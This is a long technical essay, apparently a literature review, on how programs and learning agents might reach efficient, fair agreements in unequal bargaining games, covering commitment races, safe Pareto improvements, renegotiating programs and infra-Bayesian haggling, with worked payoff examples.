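Demski says that this turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can be sure of a hare by hunting alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria. He offers the link between handshakes and learning as an intuition, not a proof, but it seems right about the programs studied so far. Both players in a stag hunt prefer the same equilibrium, so avoiding the bad one would be enough. In the unequal meeting game, the players would still have to choose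 between A and B.

### Is there a best player?

In the comments, cousin_it claimed more generally that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because which player does best depends on who else exists. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim at different ones, the best strategy depends on which of them one meets.

Transparency lets a program read its opponent and adapt, which might seem to weaken this argument. In the meeting game, Row's program could go to A against a Column that always goes to A, and to B against one that always goes to B, doing as well as possible against both.

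But the claim survives if opponents can read programs too. Consider two possible programs for Column:

- The stubborn program always goes to B.
- The testing program works out what Row's program would do against the stubborn program. It goes to A if Row's program would still go to A, and otherwise goes to B.

No program for Row does best against both the stubborn program and the testing program. To do best against the stubborn program, Row must go to B and get 1. The testing program will then also go to B, so Row can get at most 1 from it too. If Row would insist on A instead, it gets 4 from the testing program but 0 from the stubborn one. Insisting on A has the higher average payoff if the probability of meeting the stubborn program rather than the testing one is below 3/4.

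This rules out a theory whose followers do best against every opponent. Demski replied that he wasn't asking for one. A single player can't do best in every environment either, but decision theory can still identify the best policy given the player's uncertainty about the environment. He wanted an equally satisfying account for games, where the other players' choices depend on how they expect this player to choose.

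The argument is also compatible with a standard that applies only when followers of the same theory meet. For example, a theory could require its followers to use a fair coin in the meeting game when they recognise each other as followers, and to punish anyone who claims to follow it but doesn't use the coin. Its followers would average (2.5, 1.5) together, and this result would not be wrong just because stubborn programs exist elsewhere. The choice of a fair coin over some other division would still need a justification, which the veil of ignorance could not provide.

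### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen when players who could commit too early meet players like themselves. It focuses on "consequentialists", here meaning agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if someone created the threat to exploit it. It also makes threats when it expects others to give in.

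Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Concern for reputation may keep the others from giving in, as when someone refuses a schoolyard bully to discourage further bullying, but not if the stakes are high enough. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing earlier.

Agents can clash even when they mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

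The same thing can happen in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, about (2.65, 1.51), while Column insists on the Nash solution, about (2.33, 1.75). If each has committed to defecting against anyone who demands more, both get 0. The two solutions differ by less than a third of a unit for either player, and both players would have preferred either solution to getting 0.

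Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem. He considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could make it credible more easily than a person can. He adds that such fights do happen among people, especially where there is no government.

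### Refusing to reward early commitment

If binding oneself early helps only because others give in, they could stop giving in. Under Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, they refuse just often enough that binding oneself no longer helps. Suppose Column thinks the fair coin in the meeting game is right, and Row has bound itself to A. Column follows with probability just under 5/8 and otherwise goes to B. Row then expects just under 2.5, slightly less than it would have expected from accepting the coin. Column also does worse than if it always followed, expecting about 0.63 instead of 1.

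The rule deters Row only if Row expects Column to use it. If one Column in ten always follows and the rest use the rule, Row averages about 2.65 by binding itself. To remove the gain, the other nine would have to follow with probability below 7/12. If half of all Columns always follow, the rest must follow less than a quarter of the time. If more than five eighths always follow, Row won't be deterred even if the rest always refuse. How often a player should refuse therefore depends on how the other players its opponent might have faced would act.

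*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from 2025, proposes a different remedy.

According to this post, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be under no real pressure to commit quickly. It only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, so it can refuse to look, think for as long as it needs, and then commit to something moderate.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Column refuses any Row that has bound itself to A, except one that did so without realising that Column might make this exception. Column seems to have no reason not to add the exception, since it gains 1 instead of 0 against such a Row and can't encourage a Row that thinks the matter through to bind itself to A. But then Row gets 4 if it binds itself without thinking, and not if it is careful.

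A commenter on the post answered that refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become inflexible. If many inflexible players were made that way by someone who hoped to profit from it, others will learn to suspect all inflexible players and refuse. This is a good reply when whoever made the earlier decision could foresee the refusal, but it doesn't cover a Row that bound itself in real ignorance.

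### Policies that stay open to later reasoning

A player who commits early may also overlook something important. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, studies players who have not thought of some relevant possibility. A closed-minded player keeps to its original plan when it discovers the possibility. An open-minded player works out what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

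Their example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor, in which the predictor moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves after the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in its own interest, so it swerves if she would always drive on. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever she does.

If Alice knows about both types, always driving on gives her an average payoff of −10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy. Swerving whenever the predictor drives on gives her −1. So she should be ready to swerve if that probability is above 1/10.

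Now suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors and plans always to drive on. She sees the predictor drive on, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is open-minded and decides that her original prior should have given this a probability of 1/2, she swerves and gets −1. Her old plan would have averaged −5 under that prior.

But a normal predictor can exploit this. It drives on to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, because a player who puts safety first would keep driving into crazy predictors. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) later defended an open-minded version of the theory too.

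Openness corrects oversights, but it doesn't determine which player should give way when both fully understand the meeting game. Row can consider every possibility and still conclude that binding itself to A is worth the risk.

### Would sophisticated players avoid the clash?

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even very capable players may clash, although an agreement would be better for both. A clash is always a mistake in hindsight, but risking one can be the best policy given what a player believes beforehand. He makes the same point about open-mindedness, since two updateless players who both avoid depending on each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of chicken, and they needn't share a prior.

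DiGiovanni also doubts that refusing unfair demands solves the problem. Refusing works if nearly all capable players adopt the same policy, or if the other player chooses its policy in response to the refuser's. He sees no good reason to be confident of either. A player who commits to fair terms does so before seeing the other's demand, because waiting would leave it open to exploitation. The other player may avoid waiting for the same reason and commit to a high demand.

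A commenter, interstice, suggested that a player might read the other's source code and see that it will reject high demands, or might learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities, but pointed out that a player committed to a high demand can equally expect the other to read its source code and make a compatible offer.

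He also doesn't expect competition to lead everyone to the same way of bargaining. Capable agents may converge on the most effective methods for solving natural problems, but the most effective way to bargain depends on which other agents one has met, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. This applies the no-best-player argument to how agents develop.

DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more kinds of agent will accept fair demands than will accept aggressive ones. He claims only that the arguments he criticises don't establish this. I think he is right about players who are merely capable, but his case is weaker for players who use the same procedure and can verify that they do. If they had a common standard, they could apply it without racing to choose a policy first.

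DiGiovanni notes that following the same decision theory would not be enough for that, because two followers may model the situation differently. Suppose Row and Column both accept Nash's bargaining solution in the meeting game, but Row takes (0, 0) as the disagreement point and Column takes the security levels, (2/3, 1/2). Row then demands 3.5 and Column demands 47/36, or about 1.31. If Row gets 3.5, Column can get at most about 1.17, so they clash if both have committed to their demands.

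## Safe Pareto improvements, a weaker demand

Players who disagree about the right outcome can still agree that a clash is bad. This suggests a weaker demand that doesn't require a particular outcome. The players should change the procedure so that clashes do less harm and nobody ends up worse off, no matter how they would have played.

### Players who instruct representatives

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced this idea for players who let representatives play for them. Each player trusts its representative to play well, but can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. A new set of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to give every player at least as much as telling the representatives to play the original game.

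The players want certainty because their expectations may conflict. In the unequal meeting game, Row may expect the representatives to meet at A while Column expects them to meet at B. Row would then reject any agreement worth less than 4 to Row, and Column would reject any worth less than 2 to Column. No outcome meets both requirements.

In the main example, two countries want the same desert. Each can demand it or give way, with or without an army. Bringing an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both would normally bring one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each gets -3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. If neither brings an army, the payoffs are the same, except that when both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1.

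The countries therefore tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to bargain as if two demands still cost each side 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the representatives play:

- They never use a strictly dominated move, and removing such a move doesn't change what they do.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scales of the utilities.

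To the representatives, the new game is the old one with different names. If they would have gone to war, they now both make demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of -3. In every other case the payoffs stay the same. Each country makes its instruction conditional on a matching one from the other, which could otherwise send its army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such arrangements can be program equilibria, provided the original way of playing gives each player at least its security level.

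The meeting game has no dominated moves, but another of their methods works for it. Each representative chooses a token, A or B, and the players decide in advance the outcome of each combination. If the tokens match, the players meet at that place. If they don't match, a fair coin chooses the place, giving expected payoffs of (2.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 0) or (-1, -1). The representatives still have to treat a mismatch as if it had its old payoffs, or they would have less reason to avoid one.

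However, any other odds would also be better for both players than a mismatch. Row wants the coin to favour A and Column wants it to favour B, so they now have to bargain over the odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty, which later work calls the SPI selection problem.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to a designer who chooses which game other people will play. The designer can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach in either.

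### Players who choose for themselves

It may be hard to prove that a representative is acting on false payoffs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore study promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game. The players choose the tokens themselves, and the payoffs attached to the tokens are real. So that the players choose as they would have before, each player's new payoffs must be the old ones multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

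This condition rules out any improvement in the unequal meeting game. Both meetings are efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave Row's payoffs of 4 and 1 as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so Row must still get 0 from a clash. The same argument applies to Column.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players make further commitments. They can commit to destroying some of their own payoff, which makes improvements possible in some additional games but not in the meeting game. They can also commit to paying each other, which does make an improvement possible in the meeting game if we treat its payoffs as money. Column's payoffs stay the same, and Row's payoff u becomes 8/3 + u/3. For example, when both players choose the token for B, they actually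 meet at A and Row pays Column 1, for payoffs of (3, 2) instead of (1, 2).

This is safe, but Row gets all the benefit. Meeting at A already gives the highest possible total, so Column's payoff there has to stay at 1. Column's other payoffs lie both above and below 1, and a rescaling that raised those on one side would lower those on the other. So no improvement of this kind can help Column.

The same paper also lets players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on which tokens they choose. Improvements then exist in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In experiments on randomly generated games, the new commitments, especially payments, produced more frequent and larger improvements than earlier methods.

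### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who do have probabilities. Each player has beliefs about the other's program and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so players can still clash by binding themselves to different places.

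A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a rule that proposes improvements on inefficient results. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, find the outcome that each program's rule proposes instead. Each proposal must be at least as good for both players as the default result.
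4. If the proposals match, play that outcome. Otherwise, keep the default result.

Suppose Row's default is always to go to A and Column's is always to go to B, so the default result is (0, 0). If both players' rules are to propose a fair coin, their expected payoffs are (2.5, 1.5). If Row's rule is to propose A and Column's is to propose B, they stay at (0, 0).

A player has little reason not to add such a rule to its program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the player acts as it would have without the rule. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as before. This argument assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation, meaning that when no renegotiation takes place, Column's program treats Row's renegotiating program as it would have treated Row's default alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same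 payoff either way prefers to renegotiate.

The players still have to propose the same outcome. A more elaborate version makes this easier by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. The players don't need to bargain over this rule, because they can offset any bias in it by changing which outcomes they announce.

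### A guaranteed minimum

Under suitable assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player gets at least the lowest payoff it has in any efficient outcome. They call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the unequal meeting game, the efficient outcomes run from (1, 2) to (4, 1). Each player's lowest payoff among them is 1, so the guarantee is (1, 1). Each player would get 1 by giving in completely and going to the other's favourite place. The guarantee is better for both players than the clash at (0, 0) and their security levels with random strategies, (2/3, 1/2).

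No single cell of the table gives (1, 1), but the paper allows players to randomise together. They could, for example, meet at A with probability 1/7, meet at B with probability 3/7, and each go to their own favourite place with probability 3/7.

Suppose that Row's program at first accepts only (4, 1) as an improvement on the clash, and Column's accepts only (1, 2). Row's program then adds to its set every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row at least 1. Column's adds every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and Column at least 1. The two enlarged sets have only (1, 1) in common, so the players get that instead of (0, 0).

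Row can make this addition without letting a stubborn Column get more than it would by giving in. If Row also offered the fair coin, a Column otherwise willing to accept A would have a reason to refuse, because the coin would give Column 1.5 instead of 1.

The addition also has to depend on what the other player announces. Suppose the original sets overlap at an outcome worth (1.8, 0.9). If Row added (1, 1) and Column accepted it, the players might end up at (1, 1), and Row would lose 0.8. Row's program therefore first computes the result without the addition, then adds only outcomes that give Row at least 1.8 and Column exactly 1.

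The proof makes two assumptions about beliefs. As before, each player is certain that programs which don't renegotiate won't punish those that do. Each is also certain that if it adds outcomes in this way, the other will either leave its own set unchanged or add only outcomes from the same addition. The proof also restricts the rule for choosing from the overlap. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the previous choice, the new choice must be too.

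With these assumptions, the addition never lowers a player's expected payoff. The proof does not rule out that the payoff stays the same, so the players must also prefer the larger set in that case.

### Why the guarantee goes no further

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation need not take the players from (1, 1) to an efficient outcome, even if they renegotiate for many rounds and improve on the previous result each time.

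Suppose Row believes that by the last round Column will almost certainly accept (3.97, 1.01), and might even accept (4, 1). Row then has no reason to offer Column more than 1.01. If Column is similarly confident about Row, it may offer Row no more than 1.03. The players end up at (1.03, 1.01). Each made the best choice given its beliefs, but both were wrong about the other. The paper's assumptions allow such beliefs, so the assumptions can't guarantee noticeably more than (1, 1).

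The guarantee is weaker still in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. The efficient outcomes include (-1, 3) and (6, -1), so by the paper's definition the guarantee is (-1, -1), which is less than the 0 each player can secure by defecting. Even if we count only the efficient outcomes that give each player at least their security level, from (0, 8/3) to (14/3, 0), each player's lowest payoff is 0, so the guarantee adds nothing to the security levels.

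The additions to the programs don't help either. Starting from mutual defection, Row would add outcomes that give Column 0, and Column would add ones that give Row 0. The only outcome in both sets is (0, 0), where the players already are. The guarantee helps in the meeting game because giving in is better than clashing, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving in means cooperating with a defector, which is worse than mutual defection.

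The players of the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma could still agree on something better, and here they know what would happen if they didn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat mutual defection as certain in the ordinary game because defecting is dominant, and the same reasoning applies to the unequal one. Every outcome that gives both players at least 0 is then safe, including (2, 2), Nash's (7/3, 7/4) and the one-sided (14/3, 0). Requiring safety therefore resolves none of the dispute about fair division.

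### What the demand leaves open

One advantage of requiring a safe improvement is that the players don't need a shared standard of fairness. Another is that the guaranteed minimum doesn't depend on the units of utility, because it compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. A renegotiating program also loses nothing against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, as long as the opponent doesn't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

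But a desideratum should also constrain the default play, and this one doesn't. If the players' defaults always lead to A, the result is efficient and no safe improvement exists, and the same is true if they always lead to B. A theory that favoured Row in every such game would therefore satisfy the demand as well as one that treated the players evenly.

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the case for these improvements. An improvement may be better than the default without being better than every other option. Row, for example, might prefer binding itself to A over both the default and its improved version. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, discusses this gap in a 2026 research agenda. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address it by starting from any programs the players might have chosen, including one that always goes to A.

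### Cheaper failures may encourage harder bargaining

All these comparisons hold the default programs fixed. A player who expects to lose little from a clash may choose a more aggressive default.

The earlier game of binding oneself or waiting shows how serious this could be. Two players who wait toss a fair coin to choose the meeting place, and two who bind themselves clash. If the guarantee replaces the clash at (0, 0) with (1, 1), the game becomes:

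| | Column binds itself to B | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| Row binds itself to A | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Row waits | 1, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Binding oneself is now never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other player might wait. If both players bind themselves, each gets 1, which is less than the coin would give them and less than their averages of 1.6 and about 1.33 in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. An improvement that is safe for every fixed pair of programs can therefore leave both players worse off once they choose their programs with the improvement in mind.

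Making a clash less harmful can also change what the players agree to. Nash's bargaining solution for the meeting game is (3.5, 7/6) when the disagreement point is (0, 0), and (2.5, 1.5) when it is (1, 1). If the players recalculated their demands accordingly, Row would have a good reason to reject the guarantee.

The usual reply is to make the improvement conditional on unchanged demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a condition called participation independence, under which a player demands what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part in the improvement. Suppose Row offers (1, 1) only if Column meets this condition. If Column bargained harder because Row renegotiates, it would lose the offer, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder.

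The agenda concedes that the program with announced sets needs reworking for this reason. The program makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the agenda says the formal details still need checking. Players may also respond to crude facts about each other, such as whether the other renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against those who do.

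Participation independence also doesn't exclude the problem in the table. A Column bound to B goes to B whether or not Row renegotiates, so it satisfies participation independence. But suppose Column thinks there is an even chance that Row will bind itself. If a clash gives Column 0, its expected payoff is 1.25 from waiting and 1 from binding itself, so it does better to wait. If the guarantee raises Column's clash payoff to 1, the expected payoff from binding itself rises to 1.5, while waiting still gives 1.25. The guarantee has therefore made Column more aggressive, although its finished program treats every Row alike.

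A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, would exclude this Column. It requires a player to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. The agenda leaves open whether this condition is necessary. The condition would also be harder to check, because Row would have to read the reasoning Column used to choose its program as well as the program itself.

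## Agreement reached by learning in repeated games

A safe improvement leaves the players' demands unchanged, but players who meet many times can also change their demands in response to each other. This suggests a requirement for learners, that those who meet repeatedly should reach an efficient outcome even if nobody designed them to match.

Repetition alone doesn't bring this about because, by the folk theorem, repeated games can have many inefficient equilibria. The players have to reach a good one, and the obvious first step is for each to learn how the other behaves.

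### Why learners have trouble predicting each other

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior that assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the other player's strategy, and updates it after every round. The learner will come to predict the other player if its prior gives the true strategy any positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) called this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet when the other player is also a learner. Suppose Row considers every program that uses at most a certain amount of computation. To choose well, Row must compare all of these programs, which takes more computation than any one of them uses. Row's own program is therefore not among those Row considers, and neither is Column's if Column has the same design.

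Small sets of strategies can avoid the problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies only has to decide when to start defecting, so its best response is also in the set. But two players with a grain of truth can still do badly. If each expects the other to defect early, both defect early, and in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma they then get 0 for ever.

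Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem for a much larger set of strategies, including every strategy that a program can compute. They let the players' programs consult a reflective oracle, which avoids contradictions by randomising. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to choose A than B, then chooses B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the two choices are equally likely and the answer isn't wrong. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such an oracle come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. A variant also works when the players don't know the game at the start.

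This is an advance on a problem that had produced mostly impossibility results, but it doesn't meet the demand. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects to an earlier version of this solution that all the players must use the same reflective oracle. There are very many such oracles, so the players need a shared convention before they start learning. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game may also still be mutual defection.

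*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also relies on reflective oracles, but its learners predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Their prior gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two similar players has a shorter description than one with two unrelated ones, so a learner starts out expecting some similarity and treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The paper proves that such learners approach an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its beliefs, including those about how alike the players are.

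That could help in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. It probably doesn't select an outcome in general, because the equilibrium builds on Spohn's, which allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarity is even less informative in the unequal meeting game, where two similar players might both go to A or might each go to their own favourite place.

### Keeping a demand until it fails

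*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, by a scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, instead studies learners that never need a full description of the other player. They use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may leave part of the world unspecified, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and the learner prepares for the worst of them.

In the post's simplified version, a hypothesis is a machine with finitely many states. For each state and each move the player holding the hypothesis might make, it lists the moves the other player could make and the state that comes next. The list can range from a single move, which is a definite prediction, to every move, which rules nothing out. Every player's hypotheses include one that always allows every move and so can never fail.

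The value of a hypothesis is the highest long-run average payoff that the player can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. For example, "Column always goes to A" is worth 4 to Row in the unequal meeting game, and "anything can happen" is worth 0, Row's security level without random strategies.

Each player starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a prior over them, and then proceeds as follows:

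1. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with what has happened so far.
2. Find the remaining hypotheses with the highest value.
3. Pick one of these at random, weighted by the prior.
4. Follow the best plan for that hypothesis until the other player does something it rules out, then return to step 1.

A player therefore begins with its most optimistic hypothesis and moves to a less optimistic one only when the other player proves it wrong. The value of the current hypothesis acts as a demand that falls over time, like a seller's asking price. The players don't need the same hypotheses or the same prior, and neither needs to know the other's payoffs.

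### What the post proves

The post proves that a sufficiently patient player gets, on average, at least the value of any true hypothesis in its set, even if that hypothesis is very incomplete.

The proof relies on the player's optimism. The true hypothesis never fails, so the player only acts on hypotheses that are worth at least as much. While such a hypothesis survives, the player gets about what it is worth in all but a limited number of rounds. Each false hypothesis fails only once, so the total loss is limited and hardly matters to a player who cares about a long enough future.

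If a player has H hypotheses with at most N states each, and its best and worst payoffs differ by R, its average loss is at most 3HN²R(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states, this bound guarantees that Row's loss in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma stays below 0.01 only if Row looks ahead about 210 million rounds. The actual loss could be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

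The proof also requires that, under each hypothesis, the player can return to the starting state after any mistake. This excludes an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever, because a player who tested an optimistic hypothesis on such an opponent could never recover.

A second proposition extends the result to the infinite set of all such hypotheses by letting the number the player considers grow with its patience.

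None of this guarantees efficiency. Suppose Row is a learner and Column plays tit for tat, copying Row's last move. Tit for tat is easy to describe, so Row's set may well contain it. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row then does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which gives it 6 and -1 in turn, an average of 2.5. Column averages 1. The players could have given Column about 1.63 without taking anything from Row, but both have to haggle to reach an efficient result.

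### How two hagglers might agree

In the post's example, the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player first supposes that the other will always cooperate, so that defecting would earn 3. Both therefore defect, and both hypotheses fail. They then try hypotheses worth nearly 3, in which the other mostly cooperates while they mostly defect, and these fail too. Their demands keep falling until both can be met at once. If the players are similar, this happens near (2, 2).

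But compatible demands are not enough. Row may be testing the idea that Column will cooperate from now on while Column is still testing something else. Column then defects, and Row discards an idea that would have worked a few rounds later.

Password hypotheses deal with this. They have the form "once I have played this sequence of moves, the other player will keep to a certain pattern for as long as I do". While a player is entering its password, anything the other player does is consistent with the hypothesis. If both players happen to finish their passwords at the same time and their patterns are compatible, each sees the other do what it expected, so neither hypothesis fails and the players repeat the pattern forever.

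Column doesn't know Row's password or respond to it, so the passwords are not signals. Row's hypothesis is more like a superstition that comes true because Column has a matching one. Kosoy has acknowledged that this looks like trial and error rather than learning how another mind works.

Success is plausible because there are so many passwords. With two moves and up to 30 states, there are about a billion simple ones. The post treats the players' timing as a random walk. If a tenth of each player's prior goes to password hypotheses, two players can be out of step in roughly 90,000 ways, so they should finish together long before they run out of passwords.

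This reasoning leads to two conjectures. The first is that in games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, the players will reach that outcome if they have enough passwords of varied length. The second is that in two-player games, either the players come close to some efficient outcome, or one plays the strategy that guarantees its security level and the other plays a best response to that strategy.

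Nobody has proved either conjecture in the post, and there are reasons to doubt them. By the time the players' demands are compatible, they may have used up many of the passwords they need. When the pattern has several steps, the players must also start it at the same point. The post suggests looser password hypotheses that tolerate small deviations. Kosoy, who supervised the work, later called the argument informal and said it didn't yet amount to a rigorous conjecture.

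Noise is also a problem because an opponent who defects at random one time in a hundred will eventually contradict every hypothesis that predicts steady cooperation. The hypotheses in the simplified version contain no probabilities, so the only one that fits such an opponent is one that allows it to defect in any round. The post leaves the extension to random behaviour for future work.

### The pub game and the advantage of giving up

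The post also considers a version of the Battle of the Sexes with two friends and two pubs. It predicts that the friends will divide their evenings between the pubs. In the unequal meeting game, Row and Column might alternate between A and B, which would give them average payoffs of (2.5, 1.5) without needing a shared coin.

Oddly, under the second ending in the conjecture, a player can benefit in this game from giving up first. Suppose Row runs out of promising hypotheses and falls back on "anything can happen". Its safest move is then to go to A every time. Column eventually learns this and goes to A too, so the payoffs are (4, 1), which is Row's favourite result. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player who gives up defects every time, the other player's best response is to defect as well, and both get 0.

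### Who gets the larger share

If the second conjecture is right, haggling usually produces an efficient outcome, but which one depends on the players. In the post's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses lowers its demand sooner. The players then cooperate some of the time, and the rest of the time the more ambitious player defects while the other cooperates. If one player has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand may drop to 1, and the result is then either (1, 2.5) or, more probably, mutual defection.

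The test games show how much room this leaves. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma the opening demands are 6 for Row and 3 for Column, and in the meeting game they are 4 and 2. If we treat the demands as falling smoothly until the game can satisfy both, the results are:

| How the demands fall | Unequal Prisoner's Dilemma | Unequal meeting game |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the same amount | about 3.71, 0.71 | 3.25, 1.25 |
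| Both by the same fraction of the way to 0 | 2.8, 1.4 | 2.8, 1.4 |
| Row's four times as fast as Column's | 2, 2 | about 2.29, 1.57 |

The algorithm doesn't choose between these rows. It doesn't depend on the units of utility, because each player only ranks its own payoffs. How fast a player lowers its demand depends on how many hypotheses it has at each level and how long they take to fail.

Simplicity does favour some outcomes. The post imagines that players keep all hypotheses below a certain complexity, so a longer pattern leaves fewer states for the password. Always cooperating needs a pattern of only one step. In Nash's bargaining solution to the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row defects alone in one round out of twelve, so the pattern needs at least twelve steps, and a given pattern of that length has about 2,000 times fewer passwords available than always cooperating. The post connects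 this with Schelling points, outcomes that people settle on because they stand out. This is a reason to expect (2, 2), or taking turns in the meeting game, if the demands pass close to them, but it doesn't make either division fair.

Designers can also exploit the dependence on priors. Row's designer can fill its set of hypotheses with ambitious ones so that Column concedes first. Row can do even better by not learning at all. Suppose Row repeats a pattern of two rounds of cooperation and three of defection, and answers any defection by Column with thirty rounds of defection before starting again. A patient Column can do no better than always cooperate, which gives it 0.2 on average while Row gets 4.4. This outcome is efficient, and the post's theorem guarantees Column no more than 0.2.

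### Three or more players

Even the informal argument for efficiency fails with more players, because some of them can settle without the rest. Once the members of a group can secure their current demands whatever the outsiders do, they have no reason to lower those demands. The outsiders then have to adapt to what the group has settled on.

In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets 0. In all other cases, everyone gets 0. The players start by asking for 3. If their demands fall at similar rates, Alice and Bob soon both ask for 2 and stop there. The result is (2, 2, 0), although all three would have preferred (3, 3, 1).

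In a second example, the players reach an efficient result by a bad process. Each of three players names a partner. If two of them name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 1/3. All three start out demanding 5/12, and eventually one pair succeeds. Before play starts, each player has a two-thirds chance of being in that pair, so each expects 5/18, less than the 1/3 they would have got if nobody had tried to form a pair.

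It isn't clear which groups can form. A group may be able to protect its members by randomising, but hagglers follow fixed patterns, which outsiders can learn and exploit.

### A learning rule that selects a division

An economic model comes closer to a definite answer. Jindani (2024), in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, starts from the same unequal Prisoner's Dilemma as the one here, except that Row gets 5 instead of 6 for defecting alone.

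Each player has a model of the other's strategy and usually plays a good response to it. From time to time, it compares the model with a long sample of play and rejects it if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. This makes the players less sensitive to noise than the hagglers are. A player may also reject an accurate model to experiment, and does so more often when its payoffs have been low. After rejecting a model, the player can adopt any new model and response, but it is more likely to choose plausible models and good responses.

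A player experiments with probability ε raised to the power f(v), where ε is small, v is the player's recent average payoff, and f is an increasing function that measures how satisfied the player is. Jindani proves that if some efficient outcome makes both players equally satisfied, then with suitable settings they spend nearly all their time close to an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs.

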